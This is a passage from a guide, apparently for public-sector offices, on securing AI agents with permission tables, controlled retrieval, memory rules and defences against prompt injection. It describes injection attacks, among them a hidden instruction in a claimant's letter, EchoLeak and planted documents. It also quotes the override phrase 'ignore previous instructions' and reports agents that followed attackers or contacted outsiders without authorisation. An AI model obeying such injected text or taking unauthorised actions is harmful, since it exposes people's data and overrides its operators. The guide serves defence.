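| Progent | Yu and colleagues, banking | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | Yu and colleagues, banking | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| SecureClaw | *SecureClaw*, all task types | 0.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw*, all task types | 0.0% | 29.9% |

Without protection, the agent in the banking test completed 79.2% of ordinary tasks, and 46.5% of attacks succeeded. Progent therefore reduced task completion by almost 17 percentage points, compared with about three in its original test. The banking test had only 16 ordinary tasks, too few to show that NOMOS is more useful than Progent. Each team also tested its own system against its competitors. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that permission systems are hard to compare because the field lacks a shared formal foundation.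 An office can use the table as evidence that such controls work, but not to rank them.

In the banking test, 12 of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved requests to pay a bill. The user had not named the recipient's account, so the rules written from the request could not specify it, and Progent accepted the attacker's account number. NOMOS stopped these attacks because it accepted only accounts that the user had named or previously paid. But it also refused to pay one genuine bill, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

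*ActGov* (2026) describes this as a general problem for rule-based controls. An agent often has to find the target of an action in outside material, which may also contain an attacker's instructions. The benefits office will have this problem when a claimant's letter gives a new address. The permission table blocks that address, so someone has to confirm and record the move before the agent can reply.

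A stricter rule can stop an agent from completing many ordinary tasks, which is far worse than an occasional delay. For AgentDojo's messaging tasks, Yu and colleagues' software replaced one rule with a broader one. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. An office should measure how often its rules block legitimate work before enforcing them.

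Some harmful calls satisfy every rule. In eight of 288 attacks, the banking agent followed the attacker's instruction to send money to someone the user had paid before. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 attacks, and the payments totalled $41,250. The attacker's account received nothing, but the user had not requested these payments. Similarly, the benefits agent could propose the wrong status for the right claimant, so the table holds that call for a caseworker.

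Simpler controls can also provide much of the protection. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) analyses published runs in which a language model chose which tools the agent could use for each task before the agent started. This allow list alone reduced attack success to 6.5% without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. Adding limits on arguments and on the order of calls improved security by only a few more points. An allow list would give less protection in the benefits office, because nearly every case needs all six tools. The office also needs the limits on arguments, because the attack with the neighbour's record uses a permitted tool.

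Newer models may need less protection against known attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two models from 2026 on 20 banking attacks each, and none succeeded even without a defence. A strict list of known payees cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a genuine first payment to someone new. If known attacks were the only danger, the list would have done more harm than good. But the models attempted some of the attackers' calls, and the gateway blocked seven of them. An office also has to prepare for new attacks and for agents that overstep without being attacked.

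*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests permissions as if the attacker fully controlled the model, inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work in 609 combinations of task and attack. Four of the attacks that got through (22%) succeeded because the policy had no rule blocking a particular combination of actions, even though the enforcement software worked as designed.

### Rules that do not mean what their authors intended

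Writing the rules can introduce errors, especially if the office has a language model convert its policies into code. Yu and colleagues found structural faults in 29 of 79 draft rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. One instruction required the agent to authenticate customers before doing anything else, but the draft rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could not have helped any customer.

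Their software repaired or rejected these drafts by comparing each rule with the list of tools. This comparison could not catch rules that worked but misstated the policy. For example, a telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule banned payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which was the only time the company would want to send one.

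The researchers found that mistake by replaying past conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful ones. The benefits office could test its permission table the same way on a few hundred closed cases. If a rule would have refused most of what caseworkers did correctly, the rule is probably wrong. The office should also include some forbidden calls in the replay, because a rule that never refuses anything would pass a test containing only correct actions.

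### How permissions fail in use

A permissions table that starts out correct can later grant more access than the agent needs. Suppose the benefits office lets the agent read closed claims in January to clear a backlog, and nobody removes the permission afterwards. By June, the agent no longer needs it, but it would still help an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend logging every change in privileges and auditing them regularly. They also want to prevent agents from changing their own privileges.

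Unused permissions are an early sign of this growth. Wei and Xiong propose dividing the number of granted effects the agent used by the number it was free to use. If the benefits agent could produce ten kinds of effect and used only six in three months, the ratio would be 0.6. Its manager should remove the other four or explain why the agent needs them. A rare but important action could justify a low ratio, so a low ratio should prompt a review instead of automatic removal.

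Another failure occurs when a system checks permissions only at start-up. In a hypothetical scenario from the six agencies, an organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and retrieve account details. It adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker later compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on stored authorisation decisions, the attacker can use sensitive account functions that should need a new check each time. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach billing and refunds.

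The benefits office can look for this failure by comparing the number of tool calls the agent makes with the number of rulings the decision point records. If there are 6,000 calls in a day but only 400 rulings, the system is probably checking once per case and reusing the answer. Staff can also withdraw a permission during a test case and measure how long the agent can still use it. If the system checks every call, the next attempt should fail.

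Permitted actions can also have side effects, as with the Canadian service agent whose drafting and routing triggered ticket closures. In the Government of Canada's account of good handling, the agent is not permitted to send final replies or change a ticket's status. Any action that resembles a closure pauses the agent and alerts staff, who have a stop button and a tested way to reopen tickets. When a surge in demand causes closures anyway, staff notice immediately and reopen the affected cases.

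Restricting the agent's tools did not prevent those closures, because the ticketing system made the change. An effect contract for routing would have listed "may close the ticket", and a draft-only grant would then have blocked the call. Without such contracts, an office has to look for side effects in the systems the agent uses. The benefits office could compare each day's status changes in the case system with the proposals its caseworkers approved and the changes they made themselves. A change that matched neither would point to an unlisted side effect or a call that had bypassed the decision point.

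## Limiting the agent to authorised knowledge sources

The permission table lets the benefits agent search only the current approved policy manual. Software can enforce that rule only after someone has decided which manual the office approves, who may read each part of it and which edition is in force.

An office has to check separately that a document is approved as a source, that the person asking is allowed to read it, and that it is up to date, because a document can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A caseworker's private notes on backdating may be accurate, but nobody has approved them as a source. The fraud team's guidance comes from an approved source, but ordinary caseworkers are not allowed to read it. Everyone in the office is allowed to read last year's manual, but its payment rates are out of date. Search software does not make these checks by default, because it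 ranks passages by how closely they match a question, and last year's rule may match as closely as this year's.

### A register of approved sources

In its guide on agents, the Government of Canada tells departments to limit and document the data an agent can access, and to reassess the risks when its data sources change. An office can do both with a source register, which lists every document set and database the agent may use. The entries below are invented.

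| Source | Owner | Approved purpose | Sensitivity | Review | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy manual | Head of benefits policy | Finding the rules for a claim | Internal | At every rule change, and at least every three months | Withdraw the old edition and rebuild the search index |
| Claim files | Head of casework | Reading the open case | Personal | Every six months | End the agent's access and delete any copies |
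| Tax record | A named manager in the tax department | Checking three months of earnings | Personal, restricted | When the data-sharing agreement comes up for renewal | Stop issuing tokens for the tax system |
| Letter templates | Head of correspondence | Drafting replies | Internal | Every year | Delete the template and reject drafts that use it |

The owner of a source has to be a person who would know if it became wrong. If a rule on part-time earnings changes on Monday, the head of benefits policy can withdraw the old page that day, while the IT team may not hear of the change for weeks. The office should suspend a source whose owner has left, as it would suspend an agent without a manager. It should also leave its general shared drive off the register, because nobody can vouch for everything on it.

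### How retrieval works and where access checks can sit

Suppose the agent needs to know when a change in part-time earnings takes effect. Retrieval usually follows the sequence that textbooks such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teach, from indexing to the written answer:

1. **Indexing.** Before any case arrives, software splits the manual into passages of a few paragraphs. It turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores it with labels such as the edition and the groups that may read it.
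2. **Search.** The software turns the agent's question into numbers in the same way and looks for passages with similar numbers. Many systems also match exact words, which helps with rule numbers.
3. **Ranking.** The software sorts the candidates and keeps the best ones, perhaps ten.
4. **Assembly.** It places those passages in the model's input.
5. **Answer.** The model writes a reply using the passages.

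The office could check access before the search, so that the software considers only permitted passages. It could also check after the software ranks the passages and before it assembles them for the model. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026) describes a system that drops forbidden passages at that point, so the model never receives them. Checking the finished answer is too late to prevent exposure, because the model has already received the text and the office's logs may contain it.

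As with other permissions, software outside the model should decide what the agent may read. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested whether agents confirm that they are authorised before they read a record, and found that they often read first. A checklist in the instructions removed nearly all of these early reads, and every model then succeeded in at least 97.2% of the tasks with restricted records. An office could use such a checklist, but the remaining failures would still expose someone's file. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) instead puts a policy decision point between the assistant and the document store. The decision point applies rules written by an accountable authority and never reads the text of the request.

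### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the office keeps its fraud guidance in the same index as the policy manual. The agent searches for the rules on late payslips, and four of the ten best matches come from the fraud guidance, which the caseworker may not see. If the software filters after the search, six passages remain. If it filters first, it can return ten permitted passages, provided the manual has that many relevant ones. The rule on backdating might be the eighth of these, in which case filtering after the search would leave it out.

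Filtering after the search also leaves more room for leaks. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 studies of ways to protect retrieval systems. One study found that searching first and filtering later exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of test queries. Other studies put the access rule inside the database and eliminated leaks between organisations that shared it. In one of those, leakage was only 0.2% over 1,000 queries to begin with, so the benefit depends heavily on the system and the test.

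If the software removes forbidden passages after the search, it can fetch more than it needs so that the agent doesn't miss useful ones. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, tested a system that fetched 20 stored items to fill five places and then dropped the forbidden ones. It found as many of the permitted items as a system that checked access first. The benefits office could fetch 20 passages to fill ten places, but if 15 of them came from the fraud guidance and were removed, the agent would have only five.

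Filtering first also has drawbacks. Many search indexes save time by looking for approximate matches, and a filter can make them miss relevant passages that the user is allowed to see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a change of policy may also require new labels on every passage. Separate stores for different groups give stronger protection, but the office has to maintain duplicates of anything that several groups need. In the book's example, an office that processes claims filters by label during the search, filters again afterwards and keeps its most restricted documents in a separate store. The benefits office could do the same, and the simplest way to protect its fraud guidance would be to leave it out of the agent's index.

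Language models are poor substitutes for fixed rules for controlling access to documents. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model to decide which documents each role could see, and it was 85% accurate. Liu and colleagues report that a simple fixed filter scored slightly better in the same evaluation.

Every filter also depends on correct labels. In a prototype that *Context Kubernetes* (2026) describes, one missing field in a connector's settings sent human resources policy to sales agents in most queries. Every permission check passed, because the checks relied on the label. Staff can check for such errors by logging in as an ordinary caseworker and searching for a distinctive sentence from a restricted document.

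### Access rights and documents that go out of date

An index often holds a copy of each document's access rights, and that copy can become outdated. Suppose an office updates its index at 2 a.m. every day, and a caseworker leaves the fraud team at 9 a.m. She can no longer open the team's files, but the agent can still retrieve passages from them for her until the next update, 17 hours later.

Microsoft (2026) acknowledges this limitation in a design for searching SharePoint, its document-storage system. If someone loses access to a file there, the search index may still show them its content until the next update. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes how a service from Amazon's cloud business can avoid this problem. The service first filters documents using the access rights stored in its index, then checks in SharePoint whether the user may still open each remaining one. This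 second check can only remove documents, so someone who has just gained access to a file may have to wait for an index update before the agent finds it.

An office that cannot check access rights live should update them more often than it updates text. Removing one group's access to a file takes far less work than reprocessing the file, and removing access late can do more harm than granting it late.

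Deleted documents can also remain recoverable, because some indexes only mark their embeddings as deleted. Liu and colleagues review a study in which an attacker with access to the index could partly reconstruct the original text from such an embedding until the index was rebuilt. Searches would no longer return the passage, so staff could easily believe it was gone. The removal procedure for the policy manual therefore includes rebuilding the index, which matters even more for documents with personal data.

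### Files that too many people can already open

Copying access rights perfectly will not help if the rights were wrong to begin with. Over-sharing means giving people access to files they don't need, often by accident. For example, a manager might save a spreadsheet of staff illnesses in a folder that the whole office can open, and it could go unnoticed for years because nobody has a reason to look there. An assistant that searches everything its user can open may bring up the spreadsheet the first time someone asks about staffing.

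The Australian government trialled Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's files and email, with 7,600 participants from January to June 2024, according to IDM's *APS Copilot Trial Highlights Information Governance Shortcomings*. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* reports that Copilot let some participants open documents they should not have been able to see and surfaced sensitive data that staff had not classified or stored properly. One agency's representative blamed poor management of SharePoint and called the problem "a governance and data management issue". The evaluation does not count the incidents, so it does not show how often they occur.

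The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, on a trial with 20,000 staff in late 2024, similarly warns that the assistant's searches may reveal files people should not have. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls over-sharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot. Microsoft correctly notes that the assistant does not give anyone new access, but it can still expose personal data in files that were already over-shared.

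Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a coding error let Copilot Chat use emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders that organisations had labelled confidential, despite a policy to stop it from processing them. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026. According to TahawulTech, a notice about it appeared on a support site for National Health Service staff in England, but the service said that the contents stayed with the people who had written the emails and that no patient information had been exposed. Cleaning up folder permissions would not have prevented this fault, because the organisations had set the right rule and the product failed to apply it.

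Before connecting an agent, an office can list the folders that everyone can open, that have no owner, or that nobody has used for years. Microsoft sells reports that do this, but a large department may need months to correct the faulty permissions it finds. The benefits office can avoid much of the problem by letting its agent search only the registered sources, instead of everything the caseworker can open. It should also test its labels after each software update, because an update may stop a product from enforcing them.

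### Why approved sources do not fully confine the answers

A model given the right passage still has everything it learned in training. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents connected to documents may also rely on this internal knowledge, often without any sign of it in the answer. Suppose the manual's new edition cuts the backdating period from three months to one, but the search misses that page. If the model saw the old rule on a public website during training, it may wrongly write "three months" in the letter, even though every source the agent opened was approved and current.

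Documents that an agent is permitted to read can also reveal sensitive information when combined. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that language models can infer sensitive facts from harmless-looking fragments, even across documents. Suppose a claimant has fled a violent partner and the office has hidden her address. A travel refund in her file gives a bus route, and a letter about school meals names a school. A caseworker may be allowed to read both, but an agent that combines them in a summary could reveal roughly where she lives. A filter that checks one document at a time would allow both. The office could limit which fields the agent receives in cases with a hidden address, or leave those cases to staff.

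Databases need similar limits within a single record. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends separate checks on the person a question is about, the area of data and the individual fields. The tax query already returns only earnings, and the office could likewise hide fields in the claim file, such as an employer's address.

### What citations, answer checks and refusals achieve

The six security agencies recommend that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from. In the benefits letter, the agent could cite the manual's edition and paragraph next to the rule on backdating. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an assistant for policy research that records a document's identifier and the position of the text it used. Ordinary software can use this record to confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the source, but not that the sentence applies to someone who has moved to part-time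 work.

A citation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, by Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, tested AI systems on questions from two official US datasets, one on health and one on federal spending. Each answer was a specific number, such as the share of adults in a county who had visited a dentist in a given year. In the first round, ChatGPT and Gemini answered 2.1% of the health questions correctly and none of the spending questions. The systems sometimes linked to the official site while giving a figure that did not come from it, which gave the answer what the researchers call a "veneer of authority".

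The team, part of a US government technology fellowship, then built MCP servers that let a model query the datasets directly. Accuracy rose from 18% to 95%. When the researchers gave models the right data, the models picked out the correct value every time, so the main difficulty had been finding the data. The pilot used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better without the servers. Even with a direct connection to the official source, one answer in 20 was wrong. If the benefits agent misquoted the rules at that rate, 20 of its 400 daily cases would contain an error. Its actual rate could be higher or lower, because interpreting benefit rules differs from looking up a number.

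Many evaluations of official sourcing do not measure accuracy. *RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026) scored chatbot answers about 20 public services in 166 countries. It gave marks for citing official sources but did not test whether the answers were true, because establishing the facts for every country would have taken too much work. A high score on such a test shows that a person could check the answers, but it shows little about how often they are right.

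People may not check the sources an agent cites. Jordan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that users clicked a link inside an AI-generated search summary in only 1% of visits. Caseworkers have more reason to check than people browsing the web, but the office should still put the cited passage next to the claim on the approval screen, so that they can check it without following a link.

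Checks on the output can also fail. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that stopped answers from repeating any eight consecutive words from a protected document. Copying of long passages fell to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one small model. This was possible because the model could express the same facts in other words.

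Refusal rules can fail when a request takes an unexpected form. Liu and colleagues describe a filter that blocked attempts in English to extract confidential text but still allowed leaks in 7.5% of Arabic queries and 17.5% of Swahili ones. An office that receives letters in many languages should test its refusals in all of them. Refusals are more useful for handling missing evidence. The benefits office could require the agent to stop and pass the case to a caseworker if it finds no current paragraph that covers the question. The office should then track how many cases the agent passes on, since an agent that refuses half of them saves little work.

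When the agent is permitted to answer only part of a question, *Beyond Document Retrieval* suggests that it refuse the question, answer the permitted part and explain the omission, or ask the user to narrow the question. For a letter about someone's benefits, the office should usually choose an option that makes the omission obvious, because a caseworker might mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

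The office also needs a record of what the agent retrieved. *AGL-1* (2026) lists the minimum contents of this record as the query, the identity of the user or agent, the access decision and its reason, and the identifier and version of each source. If the head of benefits policy discovers that a page was wrong for two weeks, staff can search the records for that version, find every letter that relied on it and correct those cases.

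### The agent's memory as a source

Anything the agent stores and later retrieves works as a knowledge source, even though no policy team wrote it. Suppose the agent handles several payslips from one supermarket and stores a note that the supermarket pays every five weeks, when this was true of only one unusual payslip. A month later, the agent applies the note to another claimant and understates her weekly earnings.

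Under the Australian Government's criterion on agent memory, agencies should manage retention and purging, keep memory auditable, replace outdated information and define rules for contradictory entries. They should also protect memory against leakage and against poisoning, in which someone inserts false information. The benefits office could apply the criterion by giving the memory its own entry in the source register. It could also set rules, for example that the manual always overrides a stored note and that notes about a claimant are deleted when the case closes.

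Under the same criterion, agencies should also capture whatever they need for record keeping. The office can do this and still purge information from the agent's memory by keeping its official record in a separate log that the agent cannot search. An auditor can then see what was in the agent's memory in March, even though the agent no longer uses it.

Access checks matter for memory as much as for documents. Liu's memory study proposes labelling each item with the people who were present when the agent learned it. The agent may use the item only if everyone in the current conversation is named on its label. A summary that draws on two conversations is labelled only with the people who were in both, so combining items cannot widen access. If the system cannot identify someone, it uses only public items.

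Liu tested the design on 10,000 simulated histories. None of the 200,000 model inputs contained a forbidden item, compared with 82% of inputs when the memory searched by relevance alone. The design guarantees that no forbidden item enters an input as long as the system identifies people correctly and every route to the memory passes through the check. A real office would have to establish that both conditions hold. Benefits work would also require a label for the case, because the same caseworker may be present in hundreds of unrelated cases.

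A labelled entry can still be false. If a claimant persuades the agent to remember that her employer always pays late, the false note stays within her case, but it can affect her next payment. The benefits office would be safest giving the agent no long-term memory at first. The agent's six tools already supply the facts for each case, and a lesson that would help with every claim belongs in the manual, where an owner can review it.

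### Planted documents

An attacker can also put a false document in a source the office trusts. The document might give a wrong backdating rule, in words similar to those a caseworker or agent would search with. The search software then ranks it near the top, and the model repeats the false rule. Defences against prompt injection may not catch the document, because it need not contain hidden instructions.

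A few planted documents can be enough to corrupt a model's answers. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five texts for each question they targeted to a collection of millions, and the models gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90% of the time. The size of the collection offered little protection, because a model sees only the few passages ranked highest. The experiment used older models and short factual questions. It also assumed that the attacker could add documents, which is the condition a benefits office can do most to prevent.

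Detecting planted text after it arrives is less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that one detection system caught every attack in a test where the attackers did not adapt to it, and raised false alarms in only 1.5% of harmless cases. In another study, attackers who knew how the detectors worked got past them up to about 96% of the time. Having several agents check one another did not solve the problem either, because one person can plant several documents that support the same false claim. Such documents got past 70.3% of these checks.

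*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends limiting who can add documents, scanning new ones and recording where each passage came from. In the benefits office, only the policy team should be able to change the manual, and a second person should approve each change. The office must accept letters from the public, but it can keep them in the claim files, outside the index the agent searches for rules. It should also keep the agent's past letters out of that index, because the agent could treat a wrong letter as precedent and repeat the error.

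### Official sources that agents can query

Some public bodies now offer their documents in a form designed for agents. In December 2025, the US Government Publishing Office (GPO), which publishes official federal documents, announced that it would launch an MCP server for GovInfo, its online collection. *US Government Publishing (GPO) Office Begins Public Preview* (Price, 2026) reported on 23 January 2026 that the public preview had begun.

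GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* explains that the server lets a model search and retrieve current documents and information about them. The server gives the same response to any model that makes the same request. The first release has only basic search and retrieval, and GPO still describes it as a preview. An office should therefore have another way to reach the documents if the service changes or fails.

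A federal benefits office could use the server to look up the text of a law instead of relying on the model's memory or a commercial website. GovInfo's documents are public, so the office would not need to filter them for each caseworker. It would still need to approve the source for a stated purpose and check which version of a law applied on the date of the claim. Even an official document may have been replaced or may not cover the claimant's situation. GovInfo cannot replace the office's own manual, which tells staff how to apply the law.

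Mendoza and colleagues note that unofficial MCP servers for federal data already exist. They want agencies to build authoritative ones, publish the code and list the servers in a federal registry. Until such a registry exists, the office has to confirm for itself who runs a server. It can then record the server's exact address in its source register and have the enforcement point block all other addresses, so that the agent cannot switch to a similar-looking server when the official one is slow.

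## Preventing untrusted text from directing the agent

The benefits office can control who edits its policy manual, but not what claimants write. Suppose a claimant uploads a letter about her new working hours. As in the earlier example, the letter contains an instruction in white type for the agent to include a neighbour's earnings in the reply. It also contains a false claim, in ordinary black type, that a caseworker agreed by telephone to backdate her support by three months. A defence that works against the instruction may miss the false claim, and vice versa.

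### Why approved tools are not enough

The program that runs the agent joins the office's instructions, the tool descriptions, the claimant's letter and earlier tool results into one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). The model repeatedly predicts the next token from everything before it. A heading such as "letter from claimant" is part of the same sequence. It may make the model less likely to follow instructions in the letter, but no part of the model enforces the boundary between the letter and the office's instructions.

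Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no such separation, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The article gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction for a recruitment system to approve it for interview.

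The attack in the claimant's letter uses only the tax query and the outgoing letter, both of which the office approved. David C therefore advises developers to imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can call.

The best-known example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cross notes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) that an attacker could use it to extract data without any action by the user. Copilot searches email as well as internal files, so an outsider can put text in front of it by sending an email. Training staff to avoid suspicious links does not prevent this attack, because the user doesn't have to click anything.

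The Government of Canada's guide on agents describes a hypothetical monitoring agent that scans documents, follows instructions embedded in one of them and exposes sensitive information. In the guide's safer version, staff design the agent to ignore any instructions it reads and test it with misleading prompts before deployment. It has read-only access to approved sources and can take only a few actions, such as adding a tag, creating an alert or sending a document for review. External sharing is off by default. When the agent behaves unusually, staff pause the run and review it before anything leaves the department.

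Telling the agent to ignore embedded instructions works only if the model complies, whereas the short list of actions and the block on sharing hold even if the model follows the attacker's instruction. The guide also recommends reducing inputs to plain text, without links, scripts or macros. This removes some routes for an attack, but the instruction in white type would remain because it consists of ordinary words. The office should show caseworkers the same plain text that the agent reads, because the instruction would no longer be hidden by its colour.

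### Filtering the text and training the model

The office could scan each letter before the agent reads it. The simplest filter blocks known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against this approach because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Other filters are small models trained to recognise injected instructions. These might catch the white-type passage, since a letter about working hours would not normally contain orders to a computer program. The sentence about the telephone call would be much harder to catch because honest claimants write similar ones.

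In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested two of Meta's filters on 8,400 emails, arranged in pairs that differed by a single clause. One email in each pair claimed an authority that the user had not given, for example that company policy had already authorised the email assistant to send acknowledgements. The other made a neutral request. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two apart, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The filters received only the email, which did not show what the user had authorised.

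Developers can also make the model itself more resistant to injection. They can mark outside text as data, which David C says makes injection harder, or train the model to prioritise its operator's instructions over text in documents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that such training reduces the risk without eliminating it, and that researchers have tested it mostly outside deployed agents.

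Training a model to resist prompt injection can also have unwanted effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3, an open model, with SecAlign, a version trained this way. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, so the agent should not have replied to any of them. When an email falsely claimed authority, the ordinary model replied in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. In a second test, with cruder injected commands, neither model sent anything. But when the user asked for warnings about suspicious content, the ordinary model flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%.

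These results come from one model and one training method, and newer commercial models do better on many tests. Even so, the results suggest that a model can learn to resist commands without learning to judge who has permission to do what. A well-trained model would probably ignore the white type in the claimant's letter, and might report it. But it could still treat the sentence about the telephone call as true and propose three months of backdated support.

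Clear limits in the instructions help prevent some of these mistakes. In another of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a colleague's email combined an authorised internal request with an unauthorised one to write to an outsider. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34% of 100 scenarios and the older GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rates fell to 0% and 12% respectively. An office should include such limits in the agent's instructions, and should also enforce them in software because GPT-5.2 still failed in some scenarios.

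### Taking away something the attacker needs

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can read private data, read text the attacker wrote, and send something to a place the attacker can see. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft, whatever the model does. Canada's monitoring agent, for example, reads untrusted documents but cannot share anything outside the department.

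The benefits agent normally needs all of them, because it reads tax records, receives letters from the public and sends letters itself. The office cannot refuse letters from claimants, and the agent could not work out anyone's support without earnings data. Outward communication is the easiest to remove, by having a caseworker send every letter and blocking other outbound network routes. But the caseworker could still overlook the neighbour's earnings in a long draft. This defence also would not stop the false telephone agreement, which would cost the office money without any data leaving it.

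The office could instead split the work between two agents. The first would read the letters and pass on only a few fields, such as weekly hours and a start date. It would have no access to tax records or the mail system. The second would use those fields and never see the letter. The white-type instruction would then reach only an agent that cannot look up the neighbour. The office would have to restrict the fields to numbers, dates and fixed choices, because a free-text summary could carry the instruction to the second agent.

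David C describes a rule that came out of a discussion between two developers. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading the claimant's letter could therefore see her file and earnings but not her neighbour's. It could pass on her request for backdating but not grant it, because she has no power to grant it herself.

The rule is harder to apply when a case contains text from several people. If the claimant's landlord writes to confirm her rent, the agent's privileges would drop to the landlord's when it reads his letter, and he is not allowed to see any of her records. The agent would have to keep only the rent figure and discard the rest of the letter before opening her earnings.

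### Fixing the plan and labelling the data

An agent can also plan its steps before it reads any untrusted text. In the claimant's case, it would plan only from the caseworker's request to review a change in hours. The plan might be to extract the new hours from the letter, retrieve the claimant's last three months of earnings, find the rules on part-time work and draft a reply. The instruction in white type could not add a query about the neighbour, because the list of steps would already be complete.

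A fixed plan makes the agent less useful when a document contains something unexpected. To catch the five-week payslip, for example, the plan would have needed a step for rereading it. The office could add steps for common exceptions and send the rest to a caseworker, but each exception it failed to foresee would take staff time.

Fixing the steps also does not protect the information that passes through them. If the plan tells the agent to extract "any agreement about backdating", the false telephone agreement ends up in the draft even though the plan has not changed.

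Labels deal with part of this problem. Wei and Xiong trace the idea to research in the 1970s on controlling how information moves through computer systems. Software outside the model attaches a label to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may see it, and carries the labels over to anything produced from that data. If a result r combines two pieces of data, a and b, its label follows two rules:

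sources(r) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(r) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

When two pieces of information are combined, the result keeps the sources of both, and only people allowed to see both pieces may see it. Suppose the agent obtained the neighbour's earnings and put them in the draft letter to the claimant. The caseworker may see both people's earnings, but the claimant and the neighbour may each see only their own. The software therefore refuses to send the letter to the claimant, however it is worded.

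Source labels can protect actions as well as data. The office could prevent text from a claimant from determining whose tax record the agent queries or where it sends letters. It could also require approval for backdating to come from a caseworker's entry in the case system. The sentence about the telephone call came from the claimant, so it could not count as approval. The agent could still pass it on as the claimant's statement, and a caseworker could check the telephone notes.

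CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, combines a fixed plan with labels. One model writes the plan as a short program, using only the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, reads outside text and returns the values the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the labels and checks them before each tool call.

This protection can make agents less useful. In the SecureClaw comparison described earlier, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the other two systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* explains that, more generally, keeping outside text separate makes it harder for agents to combine information from several sources. Benefits work consists largely of comparing information in this way.

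Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. If that is true, a system that ignores everything in the email wrongly refuses the refund. A benefits office would have to decide separately for each value whether to accept it. For example, it might accept a rent figure from a landlord, but not a new bank account. The label would identify the landlord as the source of the rent figure, but the figure could still be wrong.

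### What the tests have measured

Many early results came from AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks used in most of the permission tests described earlier. NIST built on it to test agent hijacking in January 2025. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, because models and defences have changed and a fixed collection of attacks is weak evidence of how well a new defence would hold up against an attacker who studies it and tries again.

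*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. Each attempt placed text in a document, web page or tool result that an agent would read during an ordinary task. For an attempt to succeed, the agent had to take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give the user an answer that did not reveal it. In one scenario, an email assistant marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

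Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools through text, as the benefits agent does, failed more often (4.82%) than coding agents (2.51%). One style of attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. The attackers could see the agent's conversation and knew which tool call they wanted, so the rates are probably higher than an equally skilled outsider would achieve, but they had only one message in which to succeed.

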